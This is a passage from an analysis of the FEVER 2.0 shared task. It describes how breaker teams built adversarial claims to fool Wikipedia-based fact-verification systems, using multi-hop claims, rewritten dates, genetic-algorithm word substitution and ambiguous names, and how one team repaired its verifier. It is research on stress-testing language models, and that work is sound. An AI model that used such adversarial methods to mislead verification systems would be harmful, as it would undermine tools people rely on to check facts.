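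The team wrote the multi-hop claims by hand. It chose a claim whose evidence mentioned another person or thing with its own Wikipedia page, then added a clause that a verifier could check only on that page. For example, it added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" to "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film". A verifier needs the film's page to learn that Shane Black directed it, and Black's page to learn that he is American. CUNLP's system found complete evidence for only 29% of the released claims of this type that required evidence.

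The team also added details that Wikipedia does not confirm, which makes the correct label NOTENOUGHINFO. For example, it extended "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" with "born in Seattle". McKagan, a rock bassist, was born in Seattle, but the label depends only on what Wikipedia contains. A network that had learned his birthplace from other text could therefore wrongly label the claim SUPPORTED.

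### Claims about time

CUNLP's program made seven new versions of each claim that contained "in" and a date. It replaced a phrase such as "in 2001" with a calculation ("4 years before 2005"), a range ("before 2008") or a description ("in the first decade of the 21st century").

The sums keep the claim's meaning, but the ranges can make a false claim true. If someone was born in 2003, "born in 2001" is false, but rewriting it as "born before 2008" makes it true. Hidey and colleagues do not say whether their program changed the label in such cases. If it did not, that could account for some of the claims the organisers rejected.

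The correct label could be hard to reach even when a system had found the evidence. For example, the claim "Artpop was Gaga's second consecutive number-one record in the United States before 2010" is REFUTED, and the recorded evidence is a sentence about Lady Gaga starting to plan the project in 2011. A verifier has to compare the two dates and know that an album can't top the charts before its singer has planned it. CUNLP's system found the evidence for 80% of the released date claims that had any, but labelled only 31% of all the date claims correctly.

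For multi-hop claims about time, the team searched Wikipedia for sentences describing a person as, for instance, the first governor of a place with its own page, compared the dates on the two pages, and wrote a claim by hand. One such claim was that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". To verify it, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816, and treat "lived long enough to see" as a comparison of those dates. CUNLP's system correctly labelled one of the 30 released claims of this type and earned no FEVER credit on any of them.

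A person could check some of these claims without looking anything up. One was that Lisa Murkowski's father resigned from the Senate after serving as a senator, which could hardly be false. Another was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the tournament was first held. The first Canada Cup took place in 1976, so this is true of everyone who played in it. The systems still had to return the right sentences from two pages to get credit.

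Time remained a problem after the contest. *ChronoFact* (2024), a paper on checking claims about events in time, describes temporal information as often overlooked in studies of claim verification.

### Changed words and shared names

CUNLP used a genetic algorithm, published by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues in 2018, to replace words with others of similar meaning. The algorithm makes many copies of a sentence and replaces a word in each. It keeps the copies that push a network furthest towards a wrong answer, combines them, replaces more words, and repeats this until the network's answer changes. For example, CUNLP replaced "created" with "established" and "leader" with "chief".

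CUNLP's search targeted a network that the team had trained on claims paired with annotated evidence. The team then removed ungrammatical and mislabelled results by hand. One remaining claim was "The Last Song began shooting on Monday June 14th 2009", with "shooting" in place of "filming". It is REFUTED because filming of *The Last Song* started on 15 June. Although the search targeted only one network, the contest's systems failed on about 70% of the resulting SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims.

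The team wrote another 46 claims about people or things that share a name with something else on Wikipedia. "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is SUPPORTED, because a British activist has the same name as the American actress. A verifier that finds only the actress's page will miss the evidence. All 46 claims were SUPPORTED, and the systems failed on half of them.

### Kim and Allan's traps

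Kim and Allan expected most FEVER claims to resemble each other, because the annotators had started from randomly chosen sentences. They looked for rarer situations in which a verifier's usual method would fail. Some of their claims make the evidence hard to find, and others have evidence that is easy to misread.

The table uses descriptive names for their attacks. The organisers' judgments are for the 101 claims in the released half.

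| Attack | Claims submitted | Accepted in the released half | Example | Team's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No searchable name (EntityLess) | 10 | 2 of 5 | No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents. | REFUTED |
| Alternative name (EntityLinking) | 9 | 3 of 5 | Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer. | SUPPORTED |
| Size comparison (SubsetNum) | 100 | 36 of 47 | The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh. | REFUTED |
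| Discredited statement (Controversy) | 10 | 4 of 7 | September Dossier revealed the fact that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme. | REFUTED |
| Hedged statement (NotClear) | 34 | 3 of 20 | In 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved Droz-Farny line theorem. | NOTENOUGHINFO |
| Last of a series (FiniteSet) | 10 | 1 of 5 | Since 1960, no person was executed for his crime in Republic of Ireland. | REFUTED |
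| Ordinary claims (NE) | 30 | 12 of 12 | none published | NOTENOUGHINFO |

Wikipedia's page on Harvard refutes the claim about universities because it lists eight presidents among the alumni, but the claim doesn't contain the word "Harvard". The page on the Kanha reserve lists the barasingha among the animals there, and a verifier also has to establish that this is another name for the swamp deer.

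Checking the claim about the September Dossier, a British government document about Iraq's weapons, requires reading two neighbouring sentences. One mentions the dossier's allegation that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and the next describes all of the dossier's allegations as false. A system that reads only the sentence most similar to the claim will probably answer SUPPORTED.

The team generated the size comparisons automatically with a template. A program collected regions, their areas and the larger regions containing them, and then applied a simple rule: if A is part of B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. The recorded evidence for the Nerva example has three parts:

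1. Nerva is in the province of Huelva.
2. Huelva has an area of 10,148 km².
3. Madhya Pradesh, an Indian state, has an area of 308,252 km².

The claim mentions Nerva and Madhya Pradesh but not Huelva, so a system has to read Nerva's page to know which other page it needs. The difficulty may be partly artificial, however, because Andalusia, the region that contains Huelva, is also smaller than Madhya Pradesh. Its area would settle the claim equally well, but a system would get no credit for using it unless the team had recorded it as evidence.

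### What the organisers rejected

The organisers rejected 40 of the 101 released claims. They judged 26 to have the wrong label and 23 to be ungrammatical, with nine in both groups. Of the 26 with wrong labels, 17 were "not clear" claims.

The grammatical errors were unevenly spread across the attacks, although Kim and Allan described them as evenly spread. By their own figures, the organisers found such errors in 8 of the 20 "not clear" claims, 8 of the 47 size comparisons and none of the 12 ordinary claims.

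The published example about executions in Ireland also has the wrong label. According to the recorded evidence, Michael Manning, the last person executed in the Republic of Ireland, died in April 1954. Nobody was executed there after 1960, so the claim is true, but the paper labels it REFUTED. This may be a printing error, but it is also an easy mistake to make when a claim contains a negation and depends on the word "last".

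### Papelo's claims

Papelo's entry did not qualify because it did not contain equal numbers of claims for each label, as the rules required. Thorne and colleagues do not describe how the team wrote its NOTENOUGHINFO claims.

The eight systems did much worse on Papelo's claims than on other NOTENOUGHINFO claims. They correctly labelled 76% of the ordinary NOTENOUGHINFO claims that the organisers accepted from Kim and Allan, about 49% of CUNLP's and 29% of Papelo's. Faulty claims can't explain the difference, since the organisers accepted 91% of Papelo's set, the highest rate of any entry. One of the eight systems was Papelo's own verifier, which answered NOTENOUGHINFO by default. If it got all of Papelo's claims right, the other seven were wrong on about 81% of them on average.

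### Scores by type of attack

Thorne and colleagues published the systems' average scores on accepted claims for each type of attack with more than five claims. The last column is the share of NOTENOUGHINFO claims in the team's whole entry for that type, which is roughly what a program would score by always answering NOTENOUGHINFO.

| Attack | Team | Accepted claims | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) | NOTENOUGHINFO claims (%) |
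|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size comparison | NbAuzDrLqg | 38 | 16.12 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Multi-hop claims about time | CUNLP | 24 | 24.48 | 8.33 | 7 |
| Changed dates | CUNLP | 94 | 34.18 | 27.53 | 31 |
| Word replacement | CUNLP | 71 | 29.08 | 28.87 | 14 |
| Multi-hop claims | CUNLP | 130 | 51.64 | 31.54 | 34 |
| Joined claims | CUNLP | 50 | 42.50 | 38.25 | 58 |
| Added unverifiable detail | CUNLP | 20 | 55.63 | 55.63 | 100 |
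| Ordinary NOTENOUGHINFO claims | NbAuzDrLqg | 18 | 76.39 | 76.39 | 100 |

The FEVER scores partly reflect the mix of labels. Word replacement is the only attack on which the systems clearly did better than a program that always answers NOTENOUGHINFO. Scores varied so much between the eight systems that at least one must have scored below 50% even on the ordinary claims.

The organisers' table omits the CUNLP claims about ambiguous names, although the hidden half should have contained about 22 of them, well above the minimum of five. The organisers accepted 19 more CUNLP claims than the table includes, and these are probably the missing ones.

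Hidey and colleagues give failure rates by label for CUNLP's claims, which make the attacks easier to compare. The number of claims is in brackets.

| Attack | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOTENOUGHINFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop claims about time | 98% (46) | 98% (5) | 29% (4) |
| Multi-hop claims | 88% (100) | 93% (88) | 50% (99) |
| Changed dates | 59% (49) | 80% (129) | 46% (80) |
| Word replacement | 70% (92) | 70% (57) | 38% (25) |
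| Joined claims | none | 55% (54) | 63% (75) |
| Ambiguous names | 50% (46) | none | none |
| Added unverifiable detail | none | none | 50% (50) |

The multi-hop claims with a definite verdict were by far the hardest, with failure rates between 88% and 98%. The size comparisons were also multi-hop claims, and no system earned any credit on them. The systems failed on about half of the claims with ambiguous names, not much worse than their failure rate of about 42% on the ordinary FEVER test.

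The gap between label accuracy and FEVER score helps explain how the attacks worked. On multi-hop claims, the systems chose the right label 52% of the time but earned FEVER credit only 32% of the time, so they often answered correctly without complete evidence. On word-replacement claims, the two scores were almost equal, so a system that chose the right label nearly always had the evidence as well.

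Kim and Allan's sandbox test of five draft claims had a similar result. The 2018 baseline, the weakest system in the contest, labelled four of the five correctly, more than any other system, while Papelo and CUNLP's system labelled none correctly. The baseline's correct labels were probably lucky guesses, because it never returned the team's evidence.

Kim and Allan's entry had a raw potency of nearly 80%. Because ordinary claims made up much of the remaining 20%, they concluded that the systems had failed completely on their adversarial claims. The figures largely support this. The systems earned about two thirds of their credit on the entry from the 18 ordinary claims in the hidden half, and their average FEVER score on everything else, including the rejected claims, was only about 8%.

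CUNLP would have finished ahead of NbAuzDrLqg for second place under either set of rules, given the organisers' judgments of which claims were correct. The overall scores alone don't settle this for the March 2019 rules, which counted only failures on accepted claims. But the scores by type put CUNLP's potency under those rules at 53.8% or more, and NbAuzDrLqg's at 51.2% or less.

### Hand-writing, templates and automatic rewriting

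The organisers did not publish correctness rates by type, but they can be estimated from other figures. The scores Hidey and colleagues report for their own system imply how many CUNLP claims of each type were in the released half, and the rest must have been in the hidden half. The same subtraction works for Kim and Allan's entry. The first row assumes that the 19 unlisted CUNLP claims were the ones about ambiguous names.

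| Method | Team | Claims in the hidden half | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | CUNLP | about 224 | 193 | 86% |
| Automatic word replacement, then checked by hand | CUNLP | about 90 | 71 | 79% |
| Automatic joining and date changes | CUNLP | about 186 | 144 | 77% |
| Template | NbAuzDrLqg | 53 | 38 | 72% |
| Written by hand, adversarial | NbAuzDrLqg | 31 | 10 | 32% |
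| Written by hand, ordinary | NbAuzDrLqg | 18 | 18 | 100% |

The most reliable and the least reliable adversarial claims were both written by hand. CUNLP's writers usually added one detail to a FEVER claim that annotators had already labelled, so they had less to get wrong. Kim and Allan wrote about situations whose right label is a matter of interpretation, and the organisers often interpreted them differently. Most of Kim and Allan's rejected claims were "not clear" claims, but the organisers accepted only 10 of their 22 other hand-written adversarial claims in the released half.

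CUNLP's automatic methods were nearly as reliable as its manual writing, and much more reliable than the automatic paraphrasing methods in the organisers' trials, which had correctness rates between 34% and 62.5%. CUNLP's methods made smaller changes, such as joining two claims with "and" or rewriting a date, and people checked the word replacements before submission. However, the automatically generated claims were easier for the systems than the hand-written multi-hop ones.

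The size comparisons took little effort to produce and were the hardest claims for the systems. About three quarters were acceptable, and the systems scored zero on those in the hidden half. But all 100 claims test the same inference, so they are weak evidence of how systems would handle other kinds of reasoning. Fact-checkers would also not normally meet such claims, because few people would compare a small Spanish town with an Indian state.

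Hidey and colleagues argued that their entry, CUNLP, looked stronger when they compared its 200 or so most effective claims with the smaller entries from TMLab and NbAuzDrLqg. The comparison is unfair because it sets the best part of one entry against the whole of the others. NbAuzDrLqg could have selected its accepted size comparisons, on which every system failed, and TMLab its paraphrase claims. But those two types came to only 47 accepted claims in the hidden half, while CUNLP had many more hard multi-hop claims, which covered many more subjects.

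## Could the systems be repaired?

CUNLP, the only team in the fix-it round, improved its system but left most of the problem unsolved. Its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%, and its resilience by 3.69 points to 36.61%. Thorne and colleagues do not explain in their overview why no other team entered, and neither does Thorne in his thesis.

CUNLP repaired its system by changing the design, concentrating on two weaknesses that its own attacks had targeted: handling claims that need evidence from several pages and claims about time. It trained the repaired system only on the original FEVER training claims, although Thorne and Vlachos had suggested in their March 2019 proposal that adversarial claims be added to a system's training data. Hidey and colleagues described the repaired system in *DeSePtion*.

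### Choosing pages by their titles

CUNLP's first system used a pointer network to choose evidence sentences one at a time. The repaired system added a second pointer network to choose pages.

The system first collects candidate pages: 30 from a TF-IDF search, plus others from a Google search and from the names and noun phrases in the claim. The new network keeps five of them. Whole articles are too long for BERT, so the team gave it only the titles and trained it to separate pages with annotated evidence from other candidates. BERT reached an accuracy of 90.0%, but a program that rejected every title would have been right about 84% of the time on the validation data, where wrong titles outnumbered right ones by more than five to one.

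Hidey and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", which is REFUTED. The page *Michelle Obama* is easy to pick because its title is in the claim. The page *Barack Obama* is harder because the claim never mentions his first name. The team expected BERT to help because it was trained on text, including Wikipedia, in which "Barack" and "Michelle" often appear together. This should work less well for couples few people have written about. The network also can't add a page that the searches missed, and unlike DOMLIN, it doesn't follow links between pages.

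The repaired system solved some harder cases. To check "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", a system has to identify Grant as the singer Lana Del Rey. The repaired system found her page and the page for her album *Honeymoon*, while the original system chose the general page titled *Honeymoon*.

### Choosing sentences and labels together

The other pointer network picks five sentences from the chosen pages. After each pick, it also predicts a label for the claim from all the evidence so far, whereas the first system predicted one label at the end. For the Michelle Obama claim, the correct sequence is:

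1. The network picks a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. This does not refute the claim by itself, because nothing yet connects him to Michelle Obama. The label is NOTENOUGHINFO.
2. It picks a sentence that makes the connection. The label changes to REFUTED.
3. The remaining three sentences do not change the answer, so the label stays REFUTED.

During training, the network learns to pick the right sentences and predict the right labels by reducing a single quantity:

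loss = −(1/5) × Σ log *P*(sentenceₜ) − (1/5) × Σ log *P*(labelₜ), with both sums running over the five steps *t*

Here *P*(sentenceₜ) is the probability the network assigns to the annotated sentence at step *t*, and *P*(labelₜ) is the probability it assigns to the correct label for the evidence so far. The loss falls as either probability rises. Each claim also provides five labels to learn from instead of one.

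The system chooses its final label by averaging the probabilities from different steps. This reduces the effect of one irrelevant sentence, but it could produce the wrong label when the decisive sentence comes late. Suppose the network gives NOTENOUGHINFO a probability of 90% and REFUTED 10% for three steps, then reverses those figures for the last two, once the missing sentence is added. The averages are 58% for NOTENOUGHINFO and 42% for REFUTED, so the system answers NOTENOUGHINFO even though it now has the evidence. Hidey and colleagues chose by experiment which steps to average, which may have reduced this problem. They noted that the last step has the most evidence but also the most irrelevant text.

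### Rules for dates

The team did not trust neural networks to handle numbers, so it added a step with hand-written rules. A separate program splits the claim and the chosen sentences into relations, each with an action and the things it involves, and the system keeps only the parts with dates. If several sentences contain dates, it uses the one that the pointer network ranked highest. It then applies one of three rules:

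- If the claim gives a period, such as "between 1999 and 2003", it checks whether the date in the evidence falls within it.
- If the claim gives a sum, such as "4 years before 2005", it calculates the year and compares it with the evidence.
- If the claim gives a single date with "before", "after" or "in", it compares the two dates directly.

One example is a claim that Latvia was a Soviet republic "3 years after 2009". The rules turn this into 2012 and compare it with the date in the evidence, 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. The label is REFUTED.

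These rules closely match the sums and ranges that CUNLP had used in its own attack on dates.

### The scores before and after

Hidey and colleagues tested both versions on ordinary FEVER claims and on the breakers' claims. The 1,174 adversarial development claims are the half that the organisers released to fixers, and Hugging Face still loads them from a file named "fever2-fixers-dev".

| Claims | First system (%) | Repaired system (%) | Gain (points) |
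|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, development | 69.2 | 73.17 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary, test | 67.08 | 68.80 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial, released half | 36.2 | 43.36 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, hidden half (resilience) | 32.92 | 36.61 | 3.7 |

In both cases, the gain on the development claims was about twice the gain on the test claims. The team used the ordinary development claims to decide when to stop training, and it could study the released adversarial claims while designing its repairs. Both practices could have inflated the development gains. The two adversarial figures are also calculated differently, because resilience gives extra weight to small sets of claims.

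On the ordinary test, the repaired system had a label accuracy of 72.47% and found complete evidence for 88.39% of the claims that needed it. Hidey and colleagues described its results as state of the art, but it led DOMLIN by only 0.34 points, or about 68 of the 19,998 test claims.

The repaired system had the second-highest resilience, behind Papelo's 37.31% and ahead of UCLMR's 35.83%, up from fourth before the repair. However, the other seven systems had not been repaired, and their builders had finished before the breakers wrote their claims. The repaired system also scored about three points above a program that always answers NOTENOUGHINFO, whereas the first version had scored slightly below it.

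The repair at least did not make the system worse on ordinary claims, as training a verifier on difficult examples can. In an experiment reported in his thesis, Thorne took a BERT-based classifier already trained on FEVER claims and trained it further on claims whose evidence had been edited to reverse the correct label. Its accuracy on this kind of claim rose by about 10 points, but its accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 87% to 79%. With elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for the original task, accuracy on ordinary claims fell only to 82%. Thorne tested only the labelling stage, so his figures are not directly comparable with CUNLP's.

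### Which changes helped

Hidey and colleagues also tested the repaired system without some of its new parts, on the released half of the breakers' claims. The table starts with the first system and adds the changes one at a time.

| Version | Label accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 44.04 | 57.56 | 36.2 |
| With sentences and labels chosen together | 44.29 | 58.32 | 39.86 |
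| With page ranking added | 45.14 | 63.28 | 41.91 |
| With date rules added (the full repaired system) | 48.13 | 63.28 | 43.36 |

Page ranking raised evidence recall by five points, as the team had intended. On ordinary claims, the pages it kept contained the annotated evidence for 94.7% of the claims that needed evidence, compared with 94.4% for the older method, so it helped mostly with claims whose evidence is hard to find.

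The date rules raised label accuracy by three points but the FEVER score by only half as much. A rule can correct a label, but the system still gets no credit towards the FEVER score if it has not returned all the evidence.

Choosing sentences and labels together produced about half of the total gain, even though it barely changed label accuracy or evidence recall. The system may have more often got the label and the evidence right on the same claims, as intended. It may also have answered NOTENOUGHINFO more often. Losing a correct SUPPORTED label that lacked the right evidence and gaining a correct NOTENOUGHINFO label on another claim leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the FEVER score.

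On ordinary development claims, the new design raised evidence recall from 87.5% to 90.84%. Page selection limited recall to 94.7%, so the new design nearly halved the evidence missed within the selected pages, and Hidey and colleagues expected further progress to come from finding better pages. Labelling also had room to improve, since a labelling network whose five input sentences always included the right evidence still labelled only 84.2% of claims correctly.

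### Results by type of attack

The paper breaks down the results on CUNLP's own claims in the released half. In each cell, the first number is for the original system and the second is for the repaired one. The claim counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Attack | Claims | Label accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined claims | 59 | 17.0 → 40.7 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 17.0 → 40.7 |
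| Added unverifiable detail | 25 | 48.0 → 80.0 | none needed | 48.0 → 80.0 |
| Changed dates | 142 | 31.0 → 53.5 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 27.5 → 42.3 |
| Ambiguous names | 24 | 70.8 → 79.2 | 62.5 → 79.2 | 58.3 → 70.8 |
| Word replacement | 84 | 33.3 → 29.8 | 65.7 → 75.7 | 25.0 → 26.2 |
| Multi-hop claims | 86 | 55.8 → 33.7 | 29.1 → 45.4 | 19.8 → 17.4 |
| Multi-hop claims about time | 30 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 10.3 → 13.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

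The date rules worked on the changed-date claims they were designed for, and the system labelled 32 more of them correctly. Across all 1,174 released claims, it labelled 35 more correctly, so the rules seem to have done little against anyone else's attacks.

The repairs also helped with claims that contain one detail Wikipedia does not confirm. The first system had mislabelled "Taran Killam is a stage actor" even though it had found the relevant evidence, because Wikipedia confirms that he is an actor but not that he works on the stage. Hidey and colleagues credited the label sequence for the improvement on these claims and on joined claims.

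Multi-hop claims were the main disappointment. Page ranking was supposed to help with them, and the system did find complete evidence for 39 of the 86, up from 25. But it earned credit on only 15, two fewer than before, and its label accuracy on these claims fell by 22 points. Most of that fall came from claims it had previously labelled correctly without complete evidence, which had earned no credit anyway. More worryingly, it mislabelled 24 of the 39 claims for which it now had complete evidence. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that better retrieval does not guarantee better verdicts on multi-hop claims, though they drew partly on the Columbia team's work.

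Hidey and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. A stronger tendency to answer NOTENOUGHINFO in the repaired system would fit this. The table's multi-hop row has 86 claims, about 50 fewer than CUNLP should have in the released half, and the missing ones are probably those labelled NOTENOUGHINFO. If so, every claim in that row was SUPPORTED or REFUTED, and answering NOTENOUGHINFO was always wrong. On the claims with an added detail, NOTENOUGHINFO was always right, and accuracy rose by 32 points. The tendency can't have been uniform, since accuracy also rose on the claims with ambiguous names, which were all SUPPORTED. The paper does not give the repaired system's results by label, which would settle the question.

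On multi-hop claims about time, the system still earned no credit. For the claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the first tournament, it found the pages for the player, Bobby Orr, and for the tournament, which the first system had not found, but it did not work out that Orr's birth year, 1948, comes before 1976. The date rules did not help because they start from a date in the claim, and this claim compares two events without giving the date of either.

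### How far the gain can be trusted

CUNLP had an advantage in the test of its repairs because it had written about 500 of the hidden claims, and its claims carried about 26% of the weight in the resilience score.

The released half gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. The repaired system earned credit on 84 more claims than the first one. Of these, 45 were among the 450 CUNLP claims in the table above, a gain of 10 points on the team's own attacks. The gain was 5.4 points on the remaining 724 claims, which came mostly from the organisers and the other breakers. Some of that gain probably also came from CUNLP's attacks, because these claims seem to include its missing multi-hop ones.

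If the system gained 10 points on CUNLP's hidden claims too, those claims would account for about 2.6 of the 3.69 points of resilience. If it gained only half as much on them, as it did on the adversarial claims overall, they would account for about 1.3. Either way, some of the improvement seems to have come from other teams' claims, but the organisers did not publish the repaired system's score on each breaker's set. The total gain is only about twice the standard error of a single resilience score (roughly 1.7 points), although testing both versions on the same claims makes the comparison somewhat more reliable.

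The contest did not test the repaired system against new kinds of attack. The hidden claims came from the same breakers and methods as the released ones, and the organisers did not hold another break round after the repairs. Hidey and colleagues acknowledged that they might have to fix each type of attack individually as attackers change their methods, because their system works in separate stages. They listed reasoning about sizes, counting and causes among the problems they had not addressed. Kim and Allan had already used size comparisons in an attack on which none of the original eight systems earned any credit, but CUNLP added nothing designed to handle them. The team suggested that training all the stages as one system, or rewriting each claim in the style of FEVER before checking it, could make a verifier more resilient to new attacks, but left both for future work.

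## What do the results show about why verifiers failed?

The organisers thought the systems could not reason in several steps. In their overview, Thorne and colleagues singled out NbAuzDrLqg's size comparisons and CUNLP's multi-hop claims as exposing limits in "inductive reasoning and composition of knowledge". By composition they meant combining facts about several people or things, usually from different pages. "Inductive" is an odd word for the size comparisons, which call for deduction. The organisers made a similar point about GEM's claims.

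The lowest scores fit this reading, since most of them came from claims that need several facts. But a low FEVER score doesn't show why a verifier failed. The verifier gets no credit whether it never finds the right page, finds the page but misjudges the claim, or returns a good sentence that the breaker did not list as evidence.

### Brittle systems and hard claims

A verifier is brittle if it can handle a claim but fails on a reworded version. For example, it might refute "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" but fail on "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". Both claims need the same evidence and reasoning, so the wording must have caused the failure. A verifier that fails on the claim comparing Nerva with Madhya Pradesh may have a different problem, because that claim needs steps that the verifier may never have learned.

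If verifiers failed because they are brittle, their scores on ordinary FEVER claims exaggerate how well they handle even simple facts. If they failed because the new claims are harder, those scores can be accurate for simple facts but a poor guide to how well they handle complicated ones.

The organisers did not sort the attacks in this way, and some of the placements below are debatable.

| Attack | What it adds to an ordinary FEVER claim | Mainly tests |
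|---|---|---|
| Organisers' rewrites and negations | Unusual word order, or a "not" | Brittleness |
| Word replacement (CUNLP) | A word with a similar meaning | Brittleness |
| Paraphrase (TMLab) | Phrases borrowed from unrelated articles | Brittleness, judging by one published example |
| Ambiguous names (CUNLP) | A choice between pages about different people or things | Some of each |
| Joined claims, added details (CUNLP) | A second statement to check | Some of each |
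| Changed dates (CUNLP) | A sum or a range | Difficulty, though the sums are easy |
| Generated by GEM (TMLab) | Often a second page, and sometimes an obscure meaning | Difficulty |
| Multi-hop claims, with or without dates (CUNLP) | A second page that the claim may not name | Difficulty |
| Size comparisons (NbAuzDrLqg) | A page that the claim does not name, and a comparison of areas | Difficulty |

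The best evidence of brittleness comes from the organisers' trial attacks, which were outside the contest. Accuracy on the same claims fell by about 20 points after rewriting, even when the networks received perfect evidence. The contest had no such comparison. CUNLP built its word-replacement claims from FEVER development claims, but neither the team nor the organisers published the systems' scores on the originals. The team also searched for replacements and kept only those that misled a network. The systems' failures on these claims show that harmful replacements exist and work on more than one system, but not how often an ordinary change of wording would cause errors.

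Later work found that retrieval was also brittle, though the trial attacks had barely affected it for most systems. A 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues describes an attack that used a language model to rewrite FEVER claims in conversational English. The attack reduced the share of relevant pages found through Wikipedia's search service from 90% to 72.2%.

Liu and colleagues concluded that many models rely on "shallow heuristics rather than deep reasoning". They also proposed that an effective attack must keep the claim fluent and its label correct, so that failures reflect flaws in reasoning and not sensitivity to noise. Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a verifier that reasons well about the original claim can still fail on a fluent, correctly labelled rewording. Only a test on both versions would reveal this.

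### What the training data contained

The argument that verifiers failed because the claims were difficult rests mostly on data about FEVER itself. Hidey and colleagues reported that 83.18% of the SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims in the development set need only one piece of evidence, and 89% need only one page. They may not have counted the first figure separately, since it is exactly 100% minus the 16.82% of claims that FEVER's creators had reported as needing more than one sentence. Malon examined 9,999 claims and found 623 that need more than one sentence of evidence. If a third of the 9,999 were NOTENOUGHINFO, those 623 are about 9% of the claims with a definite verdict, which suggests that the share of simple claims is even higher.

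Thorne and colleagues deliberately kept the dataset's claims simple, and their guidelines defined a claim as a sentence about a single aspect of one subject. Writers turning a Wikipedia sentence into true claims could use only that sentence and a "dictionary" of the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. The creators wanted some claims to need outside knowledge, but they worried that unlimited outside knowledge would produce claims that couldn't be checked against Wikipedia. A claim that joins two statements or compares two regions therefore falls outside the kind that builders had trained their systems to check.

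However, the systems did have training examples that needed several sentences of evidence. FEVER's training set has 109,810 SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, and counts of those that need several sentences range from roughly 10,000 to 18,000.

The 2018 contest gave builders little reason to concentrate on claims that need evidence from several sentences. On the balanced test, a system that failed on every such claim would lose only about 6 points by Malon's count, or 11 by the creators'. Malon accepted this loss when he designed Papelo to judge each sentence separately. The organisers were therefore probably right that the systems were poor at combining facts, but part of the reason is that the contest did little to reward that skill.

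Dates were more familiar, and Hidey and colleagues found them in 17.81% of development claims. Most were probably simple mentions such as "in 2001", which a network can often check by looking for the same year in the evidence. That method fails on "4 years before 2005", which helps explain why CUNLP's first system mislabelled most of the changed-date claims even though it usually had the evidence.

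Verifiers need to handle difficult claims if people want to use them outside FEVER. Hidey and colleagues cite "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa" as an example of a claim that automated systems struggle with. People do make short claims like this, but to refute it, a system has to find a smaller African country that the claim doesn't name, such as the Gambia. Kim and Allan's comparison of a Spanish town with an Indian state is contrived, but it tests a related skill.

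### Right label, unlisted evidence

On TMLab's paraphrase claims, 31 of the systems' 72 verdicts had the right label, but none earned FEVER credit. The organisers concluded that the systems had failed to identify the correct evidence. But TMLab's staff had picked that evidence by hand, as Niewiński and colleagues explained, so some of the sentences the systems returned may also have been valid.

According to Hidey and colleagues, the organisers' correctness check covered both labels and evidence. The checkers would probably notice a wrong sentence in the listed evidence, but they would notice a missing one only if they searched Wikipedia themselves.

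Missing evidence was a known problem in the original dataset. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator recorded 34 sentences as evidence, most of them about films he had appeared in. An ordinary annotator, advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim, would have recorded far fewer. A system could therefore return five sentences about his films and receive no credit because none of them had been recorded.

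Thorne and colleagues examined 961 errors made by their 2018 baseline. In 210 of them (21.85%), the baseline had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. In 274, it had chosen the right label but had not met the evidence requirement. The researchers did not report how many errors belonged to both groups, so anywhere from very few to about three quarters of the 274 could really have been successes.

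The organisers tried to correct for this after the 2018 contest. Thorne and colleagues, reporting on the contest, described the annotators' evidence as "often incomplete". Three organisers and volunteers from the competing teams reviewed sentences that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had a verdict, and 280 of those sets were single sentences. They also decided that 87 NOTENOUGHINFO claims should be SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

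These numbers exaggerate the problem for FEVER as a whole, because the organisers were more likely to choose claims that many systems had failed on. But breakers try to write claims of that kind, so the numbers may represent the adversarial sets better. The organisers did not report a similar review in 2019. They listed the limitations of human-annotated evidence as a topic for future work.

Later annotators also had trouble with evidence. *CFEVER* (2024) presents a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER. In a review of 700 of its claims, 84.4% had both the right label and correct evidence. This figure reflects wrong evidence rather than missing evidence, but it suggests that evidence lists are hard to get right even when annotators follow an established method.

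The published scores limit how much of the verifiers' failure can be explained by incomplete evidence annotation. If the organisers had accepted every sentence that systems returned with a correct label, the FEVER score would have risen by at most the gap between it and label accuracy.

| Attack | Largest possible rise in the average FEVER score (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 43.1 |
| Multi-hop claims | 20.1 |
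| Multi-hop claims about time | 16.2 |
| Size comparisons | 16.1 |
| Changed dates | 6.7 |
| Joined claims | 4.3 |
| Generated by GEM | 2.6 |
| Word replacement | 0.2 |

The real increases would be smaller, because systems got some of the labels right by luck. The paraphrase claims were probably all SUPPORTED, so a system that tends to give that answer, as Athene did in the trial attacks, would label them correctly without any useful evidence.

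Incomplete evidence could therefore completely change the result on the paraphrase claims and make the multi-hop results look somewhat better. It can't explain the failures on word replacement, GEM's claims or joined claims, because nearly all of those involved the wrong label.

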